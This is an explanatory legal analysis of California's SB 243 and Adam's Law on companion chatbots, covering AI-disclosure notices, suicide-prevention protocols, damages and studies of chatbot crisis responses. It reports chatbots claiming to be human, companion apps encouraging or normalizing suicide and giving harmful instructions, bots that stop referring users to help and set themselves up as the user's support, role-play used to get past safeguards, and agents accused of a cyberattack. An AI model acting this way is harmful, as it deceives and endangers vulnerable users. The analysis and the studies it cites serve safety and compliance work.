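# California SB 243: the duties to disclose AI and to maintain a suicide and self-harm protocol

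## Which chatbots the law covers and how it is enforced

SB 243 is a California law on companion chatbots, AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs. It applies to operators, the people and companies that offer these chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think they were talking to a human. They must also maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm that refers users in crisis to a hotline or text line. From July 1, 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

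State Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, wrote the bill and cited the deaths of two teenagers in arguing for it. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office, describes both. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, ended his life in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it and testified for SB 243 at several hearings. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to end his life. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Raine's case in August 2025.

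The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 28 votes to 5. The Assembly passed the final version 59 to 1 on September 10, 2025, and the Senate passed it 33 to 3 the next day. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's July 2025 analysis, *SB 243* (2025), mentions audit requirements that the final text lacks, and lists the private right to sue, which the final text keeps, as one of two key issues. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to CalMatters (2025), the bill had divided the tech industry and child safety advocates, and Newsom did not sign another chatbot bill, AB 1064, that child advocates thought was stronger.

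### The coverage test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers a product if it meets the definition of a companion chatbot and none of three exemptions applies. Section 22601 of the Business and Professions Code, which the bill added, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This includes meeting those needs by showing anthropomorphic (human-seeming) features and by being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

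The meaning of "including" in the definition is open to argument. In statutes the word usually introduces examples, and on that reading a chatbot with no memory of past conversations could still qualify. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's commentary on California's second chatbot statute, read the definition more narrowly and treat the ability to recall past interactions as a requirement. A company that switches off its chatbot's memory could therefore argue that the law does not cover it, but that argument might fail.

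The first exemption is for a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operational purposes, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, or technical assistance. This exemption depends on what people use a system for, unlike the definition, which depends on what the system can do. Because of the word "only", a product with one exempt use and one social use doesn't qualify.

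The second exemption covers bots inside video games. The bot must reply only about the game and be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to hold a conversation about anything else unrelated to the game.

The third exemption covers smart speakers, meaning stand-alone devices that work as speakers and voice-activated assistants, as long as they do not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce outputs likely to stir an emotional response in the user. A speaker could lose this exemption if a software update gave it a newer conversational model with memory.

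An operator is any person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, regardless of the company's size, revenue, or location, or who trained the model. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that the duties therefore reach well beyond developers. For example, a small company that builds a companion app on a model rented from a large laboratory is an operator.

Four products show how the test runs.

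The law clearly covers a romance app. The app's character remembers the user, professes affection and is meant to meet a social need, and no exemption applies.

A shop's service bot that tracks parcels and handles returns is exempt, and probably would not meet the law's definition of a companion chatbot anyway. A retailer may lose the exemption if its bot is a general model with a shop persona that will chat about anything. If customers come back to it for company, the retailer can no longer confidently say that people use it only for customer service.

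The law also exempts a video game character with scripted lines about quests. A character that runs on a language model and will answer a player who says they feel hopeless is not exempt, because it can discuss mental health. The law covers that character only if it also meets the definition of a companion chatbot. A character that travels with the player for a hundred hours and remembers their conversations plausibly meets it.

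That leaves the general assistant with memory, where the disagreement lies.

### Whether general assistants are companion chatbots

The law's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it may cover a general assistant even though nobody markets one mainly as a friend. An assistant that remembers a user's divorce from last month, asks how things are going and answers warmly is capable of meeting a social need, even if it also has other uses. The productivity exemption does not obviously exclude such an assistant, because some people use the same product for company. Eichen and Leong conclude that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

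The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyzes a later bill on pausing chatbot conversations during a crisis, which borrowed SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The analysis states that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots", because many of these systems are designed to speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter the user. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted ChatGPT's companionship features, including its ability to "act like a friend".

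The California Broadband & Video Association, a cable industry group, opposed AB 1988 because it considered this definition too broad, and asked the committee to use New York's instead. New York's definition depends on whether a system is designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which makes it much easier for the maker of a general assistant to argue that its product isn't covered. *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, had raised a similar worry about SB 243 itself. The argument has spread to other states. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that tech companies are trying to get chatbot safety rules written to exempt some of their key products.

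The committee analysis does not bind a court, and it is weak evidence of what legislators meant in 2025 because it came six months after SB 243 became law. Two other facts support the broad reading more strongly. Padilla's letter of August 2025 was about a death involving ChatGPT, so lawmakers had an example involving a general assistant when they voted. And in August 2026, with the industry's objection on record, the legislature passed Adam's Law, which reuses the definition unchanged. The broad reading, that the law can cover general assistants, therefore seems better, though an assistant with no memory and a deliberately flat manner might fall outside the definition.

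### The private right to sue

SB 243 lets a person sue if a violation causes them "injury in fact" (Section 22605). This legal term means a real harm to the person suing, so proving a violation alone is not enough. The law sets no fines and names no agency to enforce it.

A successful plaintiff can get an injunction (a court order to stop or change the conduct), reasonable attorney's fees and costs, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes SB 243 as the first AI chatbot law to give individuals an express right to sue; state authorities enforced the earlier ones. The $1,000 minimum matters most to people who have lost no money. The law firm ZwillGen notes that plaintiffs need not prove concrete monetary harm. They still need some injury, such as psychological harm.

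On the natural reading, a person recovers either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever total is larger. Someone with $25,000 in treatment costs and 3 proven violations would recover $25,000, because the violations come to only $3,000. With 40 violations, the same person would recover $40,000.

The number of violations matters, but the law does not define a violation. Suppose an operator runs a companion app with no suicide protocol, and a user talks to it once a day for 90 days, sending 40 messages each time.

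| What counts as one violation | Violations for this user | Minimum damages, one user | Minimum damages, 10,000 such users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user | 1 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Each session | 90 | $90,000 | $900 million |
| Each message | 3,600 | $3.6 million | $36 billion |

The last column is an upper limit because it assumes that the missing protocol injured all 10,000 users. A user who never discussed suicide or self-harm during the 90 days presumably was not injured. Even so, the range of figures explains why Crowell & Moring warned of class actions and "massive" damages.

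The best unit for counting violations may well differ from duty to duty. The law requires an AI notice but doesn't say that operators must repeat it to adults, which favors counting one violation per user who never got it. An operator without a protocol must keep its chatbot from "engaging with users", and a plaintiff could fairly call each session a separate engagement. Counting by message makes the most sense for the crisis referral, which is required when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but then only messages expressing such thoughts count. If 5 of the 3,600 messages did so and the app never offered a referral, the minimum is $5,000. These arguments rest on the law's wording, and a court could prefer others.

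Operators could face public enforcement as well as private suits. Section 22606 preserves all duties and remedies under other laws, including California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices. A breach of SB 243 could count as such a practice, allowing public prosecutors to sue and seek civil penalties, which SB 243 itself does not provide. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, though the case concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents, not companion chatbots.

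### Litigation so far

No suit relying on section 22605 had come to light by early December 2026, though one may exist, because complaints against chatbot companies are arriving quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports 13 against OpenAI over two days in October. Eight came from state attorneys general outside California, who mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. Four others came from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel, who had already filed a dozen in California's state courts. Many of those earlier cases are now part of a single coordinated proceeding.

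Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. It alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition, but makes no claim under SB 243. The attempt came before SB 243 took effect, but that can't fully explain the omission, because the complaint invokes another California statute, on AI systems that pose as licensed health professionals, that became operative around the same day.

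Plaintiffs could use SB 243 the way the complaint uses that statute. Under California's Evidence Code, a defendant is presumed negligent if it violated a statute and the violation harmed someone the statute protects in the way the statute exists to prevent. SB 243's protocol duty would meet these conditions for a user harmed in 2026 or later. A plaintiff could then seek ordinary negligence damages, including punitive damages, without having to resolve how violations are counted.

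No court or federal challenge to SB 243 has come to light. The closest is a case against a different California law, which will require social media platforms to display mental health warnings. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice, a tech trade group, has asked a federal court to strike that law down, arguing that it forces services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. An operator could try the same argument against SB 243's AI notice and crisis referral, since both require it to deliver a message. The AI notice would be harder to challenge because it states a plain fact about the operator's own product.

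### Adam's Law and SB 300

Newsom signed a second Padilla bill, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, after votes of 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of its duties start on July 1, 2027. The chaptered text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces SB 243's rules for known minors with a separate chapter on children. It leaves the text of the general AI notice duty, the protocol duty and section 22605 unchanged. Under the new chapter's separate remedies, prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, and a harmed child can recover actual damages, with no $1,000 minimum. The new chapter exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use and employers that offer one only to their staff, but this exemption does not apply to SB 243.

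Another bill, SB 300, would also have amended section 22602, which contains the notice and protocol duties. No record of its enactment was found. Adam's Law includes two versions of its audit section, one for use if a different bill, AB 1405, became law, but has nothing comparable for SB 300. This suggests, but does not prove, that the drafters did not expect SB 300 to pass, so operators should check the current text of section 22602 before relying on its wording.

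## Telling users that they are talking to an AI

An operator that SB 243 covers has three notices to consider, and it can owe one without owing the others.

Section 22602(a) requires an operator to issue a "clear and conspicuous" notification that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human, but only if a reasonable person using the chatbot "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". The law does not define "clear and conspicuous" or specify the wording, placement or timing of this notice.

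Section 22602(c) requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to tell them that they are interacting with AI. ZwillGen reads this to apply whether or not the minor might be misled. At least every three hours in a continuing interaction, the operator must also remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It is less clear what counts as knowing, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* suggests that it may depend on what information the operator collects. A birth date entered at sign-up would surely be enough, but a passing mention of eighth-grade homework might not be, because the section covers what an operator knows and does not mention what it should have known.

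Section 22604 also protects minors, but it requires operators to tell all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The statement must appear on the app, the browser or any other format that gives access to the chatbot. This applies even if nobody could mistake the chatbot for a person, or if it admits only adults. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the statement assumes every such chatbot is risky for minors, and predicted that the requirement would fail under the First Amendment.

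### How the general notice became conditional

The bill that the committee analyzed in April 2025 was stricter, requiring a notice to every user at the beginning of any interaction and at least every three hours after that. The July version kept both requirements. Amendments on September 4, six days before the Assembly voted, added the reasonable-person condition and limited the three-hour reminder to known minors.

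Some legislative analyses lagged behind the bill's amendments. The first Assembly floor analysis of the amended text, the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), still listed a notice at the start and every three hours. An updated analysis dropped the three-hour interval for adults but kept the words "at the beginning of any companion chatbot interaction". The statute contains neither requirement for adults. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), written for the final Senate vote, describes the duty correctly, with the condition and no timing. A plaintiff could quote the Assembly analyses to argue that the notice must come at the start, but a court would probably prefer the enacted words.

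Supporters of frequent notices worried about attachment as well as deception. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argued that chatbots that remember past sessions give the illusion of knowing the user. Both Assembly analyses describe the death of a Belgian father of two who talked at length with a chatbot named Eliza and came to believe it was a real person. If such a belief can grow over weeks, a single notice on the first day may not prevent it. The Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, withdrew its support after the September amendments, partly because they "sharply dial back notifications for users".

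TechNet, a tech industry association, argued that general assistants do not pose the same risk of deception as a realistic character, so periodic reminders from them are unnecessary. It also warned that a glitch that delayed one three-hour notice could lead to a lawsuit. Its argument that a 2018 California law already requires bots to disclose what they are is weaker, because that law only covers bots that deceive people to sell them something or influence their vote.

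Some evidence suggests that reminders do less than their supporters hoped. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes research finding that users often know, when they reflect, that a companion is not a real person, and still find the relationship meaningful. It also quotes a report by Minnesota's attorney general, which found that these products' design conveys a misleading "humanness" despite in-product reminders. A notice can correct the false belief that a companion is human, but many attached users do not hold that belief. The conditional duty suits the narrower purpose of correcting it, but lets each operator judge whether its own product misleads people.

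### An operator's choices

An operator first has to decide whether to notify everyone or rely on the condition that the duty applies only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. The condition is slightly circular, because a prominent "AI" label makes a reasonable person unlikely to be misled. The label may therefore remove the duty, and if the duty still applies, the label may satisfy it. An operator that shows nothing has to argue that a reasonable person would not have been misled, and risks damages if it loses. For most products it is cheaper to notify everyone. Operators whose products depend on seeming human have the most reason to resist, but they are also the most likely to meet the condition.

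An AI disclosure deep in the terms of service is unlikely to count as conspicuous. A label beside the character's name on the chat screen is much safer. A voice product needs a spoken notice because its users may not be looking at a screen.

Whether operators must repeat the notice is less clear. The legislature considered requiring reminders for adults at fixed intervals but removed the requirement, which is strong evidence that operators need not remind adults on a schedule. But the condition concerns a person "interacting" with the chatbot, and someone who saw a notice at sign-up could be misled six months later. A permanent label addresses this without interrupting users. Operators with users in several states may have to do more anyway. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all 12 laws require disclosure, some at the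 outset and some through repeated or persistent notices.

MatchWell, which offers companion chatbots called Digital Twins, takes the cautious approach in its *Safety Protocols* (2025), a page it labels as SB 243 compliance. It states that it discloses that the chatbots are AI during onboarding and in all conversations, and the page carries a label that includes "Digital Twin (AI)", "Not human" and "18+ only". This goes beyond what the text requires for adults, since MatchWell does not rely on the reasonable-person condition and gives more than one notice. The page also includes a statement that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, although the service is for adults only. That fits the reading that section 22604 has no exception for adult services. The words "18+ only" would not be enough to satisfy that section, because an age limit is not a warning about suitability.

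The last choice is what to do when a persona claims to be human. SB 243 does not forbid such claims, even to minors. Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, will require operators to prevent them for all users, and several other states protect only minors from them, as Tobey and colleagues explain.

Some companion chatbots readily claim to be human. Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape* in November 2026, asked several whether they were human. One character on Character.AI answered "Yes, I am", and an Oscar Wilde character on the same service replied "I am quite human, I assure you". A bot on another service, Nastia, described itself as "not quite human". None of these replies proves a breach of SB 243, because a label elsewhere on the screen may have identified the bots as AI, and few people would believe that the Oscar Wilde character was a living person.

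### Three examples

If a general assistant shows "AI assistant" at the top of every chat and says it is an AI when asked, its operator probably doesn't have to give the AI notice, and the label would satisfy that duty if it applied. But if the law covers the assistant at all, the operator must still give every user the statement about minors. Through the end of 2026, the operator must also give users it knows are minors a separate disclosure and reminders.

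A companion called Maya is a harder case because its profile includes a photograph of a young woman, a job and a hometown, and it sends the first message each morning. A user who downloaded the app from a listing for "AI companions" probably knows that Maya is an AI, but someone who arrived through an advertisement that looked like a dating profile may not. The same chatbot serves both users, so the operator should assume that the notice is required. The label "Maya, AI character" beside the photograph would be enough.

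If a companion works by voice, through earbuds, and insists that it is a real person when a user asks, the condition is met on almost any reading. A label in the app reaches only the users who look at it, so the operator needs a spoken notice.

It is hard to say whether an operator complies if it gives the spoken notice at the start of a call and the persona later denies being an AI. The operator can argue that it issued a notification and that the law does not require another. A plaintiff can answer that a notice is not clear if the product contradicts it ten minutes later. The plaintiff seems to have the better argument, because the denial recreates the false belief that the notice is meant to prevent. The operator should stop the persona from denying that it is an AI when a user sincerely asks, and repeat the notice if the persona denies it anyway.

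### New notices for children in July 2027

Adam's Law replaces the notices in section 22602(c) with those in section 21812(d) (chaptered text on GovBuddy), which applies to operators that permit children to use their chatbots. These operators must have a way of telling a child, in language and a format suited to children, that the child is interacting with AI, and must reinforce the notice "periodically during extended interactions". They must also provide usage reminders and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. An operator could therefore no longer leave the voice persona free to deny being an AI when talking to a child.

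The new rules drop the three-hour interval, but it would rarely have mattered under them because, by default, a child's session can last only one hour and total chat time two hours a day. Only a parent can change those limits.

The new law also requires operators to either determine a user's age or give all users the children's protections. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will largely determine age through a signal from the operating system or app store. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) notes that a developer that receives such a signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it willfully ignores the signal. This partly addresses another of the Tech Oversight Project's complaints about SB 243, that operators could easily ignore a rule that depends on actual knowledge.

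From July 2027, an operator that does not determine users' ages will have to give periodic AI notices to everyone, including adults, much as the first version of SB 243 would have required.

The same committee analysis covers AB 2023, a companion bill to Adam's Law. The June 2026 version of AB 2023 would have made each failure to give a child the AI notice a separate violation. Adam's Law has no such rule, so courts may have to decide how to count missed notices under the new chapter as well.

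### A possible gap from January to June 2027

The part of Adam's Law that deletes section 22602(c) has no delayed start date, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Section 21812, which contains the new notices, does not become operative until July 1, 2027. Read literally, the law leaves 181 days in which operators have no duty to give a separate AI notice to users they know are minors.

| Period | AI notice to a known minor | Reminders |
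|---|---|---|
| Until December 31, 2026 | Always due | At least every three hours |
| January 1 to June 30, 2027 | Due only if a reasonable person would be misled | None required |
| From July 1, 2027 | Always due, in a form suited to a child | Periodic, with no fixed interval |

SB 243's rule on sexually explicit content for known minors lapses in January too, but the statement to all users in section 22604 remains.

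The duty to determine users' ages has no delayed date. From January, operators must find out which users are children, or treat all users as children, even though the rules on what to tell those children do not yet apply.

The new protections in section 21812(d) are not operative until July, which weakens the argument that the second option closes the gap by bringing them forward. That argument relies on section 21811, which starting in January requires operators that do not determine ages to apply those protections to all users. Even if the argument succeeded, the early duty would bind only operators that skip age checks. Operators that identify children would have no duty to notify them, which the legislature can hardly have intended.

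The wording of section 22602(a) weighs against the more modest argument that, for a chatbot aimed at children, a court should ask whether a reasonable child would be misled. That test would require the general AI notice more often. But Adam's Law uses "a reasonable child" in its definition of harm, so its drafters could have used the same standard in section 22602(a), where they left "a reasonable person".

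The gap therefore seems real, though no court has ruled on it. SB 300 would have kept section 22602(c) in amended form, but the bill went to the inactive file on August 30, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 300*, 2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed two laws amending SB 243 on September 10. This reading is based only on Adam's Law, so another law could still change the answer. An operator that already sends the three-hour reminders has little to gain from turning them off for six months, since stricter rules follow in July.

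## Writing and publishing the suicide and self-harm protocol

The protocol duty in section 22602(b) protects users of all ages and applies whether or not anyone could mistake the chatbot for a person. An operator must not let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator "maintains" a protocol for preventing certain content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include the crisis referral, and the operator must publish "details" of the protocol on its website.

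### What the wording leaves open

An operator with no protocol breaks the law in its first conversation, even if that conversation has nothing to do with suicide or self-harm. It is less clear whether an operator with a good protocol breaks the law when its system misses one message. The operator can argue that it still maintained the protocol. A plaintiff can reply that the protocol has to work "by providing a notification" and that this user never got one. For a single miss, the operator seems to have the better argument. That argument weakens as misses accumulate, because it is hard to say that an operator maintains a procedure it rarely carries out.

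SB 243 is also unclear about what content is forbidden. It requires a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content to the user" but does not define "content". On the broadest reading, a chatbot may not discuss suicide at all, even to ask whether the user is safe. Section 22603 gives this reading some support, because it requires operators to report their protocols for prohibiting "a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user".

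On the narrower reading, the protocol must prevent only content that encourages suicide or self-harm or helps someone carry it out. This fits the rest of the law better, because operators must also report how they "respond to" suicidal ideation, and the referral itself has to mention a crisis service. The broad reading would also push chatbots toward behavior that clinicians consider dangerous. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested a rubric that rates a chatbot as having "high potential for harm" if it fails to clarify whether a user at risk is safe. Anthropic takes the narrow view in its published protocol, which aims to prevent content that "promotes or facilitates" suicide or self-harm.

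An early draft of the bill, which LegiPlex reproduces, required operators to have a protocol for "addressing" any suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user disclosed in the chat. The protocol would not have had to cover a chatbot that raised suicide unprompted, although the California Legislature's April 2025 analysis shows that operators would have had to count such occasions. The enacted text instead regulates what the chatbot produces, and the user's words matter only as the trigger for the referral. The legislative record barely explains the change. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists other recent amendments but still describes a protocol for "addressing" what users express.

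Adam's Law uses narrower language for children than section 22602(b) does. From July 1, 2027, section 21812(d)(1) (chaptered text on GovBuddy) will require operators that admit children to mitigate any material risk that the chatbot generates a statement that "promotes" suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm content. A plaintiff could argue that the legislature left "promotes" out of section 22602(b) on purpose, so the older section must forbid more. But section 22602(b) protects children too, so if it already banned all discussion of suicide, a later ban on promoting it to children would add little except new penalties.

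The "details on the protocol" that an operator publishes must go beyond announcing that a protocol exists, but they need not include the whole protocol. MatchWell's page is a brief example. It states that when MatchWell detects "self-harm signals" it blocks replies and gives the user 988, the Crisis Text Line and advice to contact emergency services if in immediate danger. It does not explain how MatchWell detects the signals. The page may be enough, since a reader learns what will happen, but a general description of the detection method would make it easier to defend. The law can hardly require operators to publish exact trigger phrases, since these would show users how to avoid the referral.

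### One conversation from detection to follow-up

Suppose a woman has talked to a companion app most evenings for two months. One night, while complaining about work, she writes that she is tired of being alive.

The operator needs a way to detect messages that suggest suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but Section 22602(b) prescribes no method. The operator can rely on the chatbot's own model, run a separate classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories), or do both. CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services*, a companion app's safety page, describes real-time scanning of every user message. A scanner that reads one message at a time would probably catch an explicit message, but it could miss a vaguer remark whose meaning depends on what the user said last week.

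Once the system has flagged the message, the service can let the companion keep talking, replace its reply with a scripted message, or block the reply. MatchWell blocks the reply. Daydream Center, a small companion service, also blocks it, pausing the conversation and filling the screen with crisis resources. If the user closes the panel, Daydream does not treat that as a sign of safety and assesses the next message from scratch. Anthropic displays a banner and has its chatbot, Claude, continue the conversation supportively. Blocking the reply is the surest way to avoid forbidden content, but it also prevents the companion from asking the woman whether she is safe. Bentley and colleagues' rubric treats asking at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts as best practice.

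The law specifies only one part of the exchange, the crisis referral. The referral must direct the user to crisis service providers, so suggesting that the user talk to a friend is not enough. The operator does not have to name 988, supply a link or use particular words. The law also sets no deadline, though a referral that arrived the next morning would defeat its purpose. A short message with one number to call and one to text is probably better than a directory, since chatbots lose points under the rubric for providing resources in an overwhelming way.

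Suppose the user answers that she doesn't want to call anyone. SB 243 does not address refusals, so the companion can drop the subject, repeat the hotline number, ask why she doesn't want to call, or suggest texting if speaking aloud is the obstacle. If she writes an hour later that she still wants to die, she has expressed suicidal ideation again, and on the natural reading of the law the operator must refer her again. The law does not require a person to read the conversation or contact anyone on her behalf.

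### Four messages that test the trigger

**"I wish I were dead."** This message triggers the referral. The user mentions no plan, but suicidal ideation includes a passive wish to die.

**"I tried to end my life when I was nineteen."** The statute sets no time limit, so a past attempt may count. An operator could argue that "expresses" implies a present state of mind, but it should probably give the referral anyway. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people with lived experience, identifies past behavior as the strongest predictor of suicide. The tone of the referral matters, because a full-screen alarm could feel like a rebuke to someone describing a recovery.

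**"My friend keeps saying she wants to die. What should I do?"** The user is reporting someone else's thoughts, so the law probably does not require a referral. A referral would still help, because people worried about a loved one can use 988 themselves, according to the California Department of Public Health. Anthropic's detection system covers this case.

**"Write a scene where the old captain says he has no reason to go on."** The captain, not the user, expresses the thought, so a referral is probably not due. But users of companion apps often speak through characters, and Saltz and Leibowicz cite a writer who used role-play to get past a chatbot's safeguards while actively suicidal. The broad reading of "content" would forbid the scene itself. *Suicide And Self-harm*, the content rules of the character chat service JanitorAI, allows suicidal themes in serious stories that do not encourage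 or romanticize suicide. Anthropic shows its crisis banner when fiction centers on suicide, which gives the referral without stopping the story.

An operator whose system cannot tell these messages apart could refer the user in all four cases. An unnecessary referral does little harm if the conversation can continue.

### What companies have published

Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) covers Pi, a conversational assistant. It commits Pi to acknowledging the user's distress, directing the user to local crisis services and sometimes pausing the chat. It cites section 22601, which contains the law's definitions, though the protocol duty is in section 22602.

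We found no OpenAI page labelled as an SB 243 protocol, but several pages describe what ChatGPT does. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that classifiers block replies that go against the model's safety training, and that ChatGPT refers US users who express suicidal intent to 988. *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes local helplines that users can contact through one-click messages. OpenAI also offers a trusted contact feature, in which another person agrees to receive alerts. An OpenAI help page says an alert may be sent if automated systems and trained human reviewers conclude that someone may be talking about suicide in a way that raises a serious safety concern.

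| Operator | Detection | Crisis referral | Human review | Contact with others | Cites SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated; includes worry about others and fiction | Banner with 988, Crisis Text Line or regional services | Internal procedures for concerns reported by users or third parties | None described | No |
| Inflection AI | Method not described | Local services, given by Pi | None described | None described | Yes, by code section |
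| MatchWell | Method not described | 988 and Crisis Text Line; replies blocked | None described | None described | Yes, by name |
| OpenAI | Automated monitoring and classifiers | 988 or local helplines | Yes, before an alert to a trusted contact | Trusted contact | No SB 243 page found |

Anthropic's protocol does not mention the law but follows its wording closely. It uses the phrase "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", refers to evidence-based methods, and ends by warning that the service may not be suitable for some people, including minors. Writing this way lets a company that makes a general assistant meet the duty without conceding that its product is a companion chatbot. OpenAI's approach is riskier because users have to piece the protocol together, although the law does not require it to be on a single page.

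We found no SB 243 protocol for Replika or Character.AI, though either company may have one. Futurism reported Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In 2024, it reported that Character.AI had added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline when they type certain phrases. An older post by Replika describes a "Get Help" button that leads to a hotline number if the user taps "I'm in crisis". A button like that would not satisfy section 22602(b) by itself, because the operator has to provide the notification when the user expresses suicidal thoughts, whether or not the user looks for it.

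Saltz and Leibowicz summarize the public policies of other large companies as of February 2026. If a prompt very likely concerns suicide or self-harm, Google's Gemini directs the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. Meta offers developers an optional safety model that can block such content. xAI's Grok shares crisis resources, but reportedly not consistently. It is unclear from the summary whether these three companies have published protocols for SB 243.

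### How chatbots respond in simulated crises

Three studies from 2026 tested different parts of the problem. The results most favorable to the industry come from *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), which ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September. The opening disclosures ranged from a passive wish to die to an intent to act. Every conversation included a referral to outside help, in the first reply in 99.7% of cases, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource.

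The simulated user then declined help up to ten times. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped early were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. But persistence did not guarantee good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject, and across all chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the user from getting it.

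These results show that current models can make the referral that SB 243 requires. The researchers tested the models directly, without the instructions and safety layers that a finished product may add, so the results do not show that any operator complies. It is also unclear whether an operator breaches the law if its chatbot stops making referrals after a user refuses one. A reply such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you" does not itself express suicidal thoughts, so it may not trigger a second referral.

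Finished products did much worse in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which ran 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each through public chatbot interfaces. It tested Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general chatbots, using six personas who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Crisis-referral coverage was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general chatbots. In 170 of the 240 planning-stage conversations with companion apps, the chatbot glorified or normalized suicide, encouraged the user toward it, or gave harmful instructions. Such replies are covered even under the narrow reading of "content".

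This is the strongest evidence that some operators' protocols do not work, but it does not prove a breach in California. The personas were Singaporean and sometimes used Singlish, which may have affected detection. An AI judge scored the transcripts and could have missed a pop-up outside the chat text. Even so, only a very large error would explain a referral figure as low as 5.4%.

The users in both studies disclosed suicidal thoughts. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, looked at people who reveal distress gradually. With three mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, and gave six models the same five cues either in one message or spread across a 21-turn everyday conversation. Four models met the support workers' standards in 26–59% of conversations when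 the cues came together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. The other two, both Claude models, met the standards in 68–97% and 59–87%.

A model can fail this test without its operator breaking SB 243. Someone who mentions poor sleep, skipped meals and missed classes on different days has not expressed suicidal ideation, and Peart and colleagues criticize California's law for not addressing such distress. An operator that tests its protocol only with explicit statements would cover the cases that trigger the legal duty but still miss many people who need help.

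### Whether a hotline message is enough

A safety plan is a written list of warning signs, coping strategies and people to contact that a clinician and patient draw up together. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. They also describe the "warm handoff", in which a provider connects the person directly to further care. One study they cite found this significantly more effective than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. SB 243 doesn't require a safety plan or a warm handoff. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* mentions a free safety plan alongside its helplines, so at least one operator already goes beyond the minimum.

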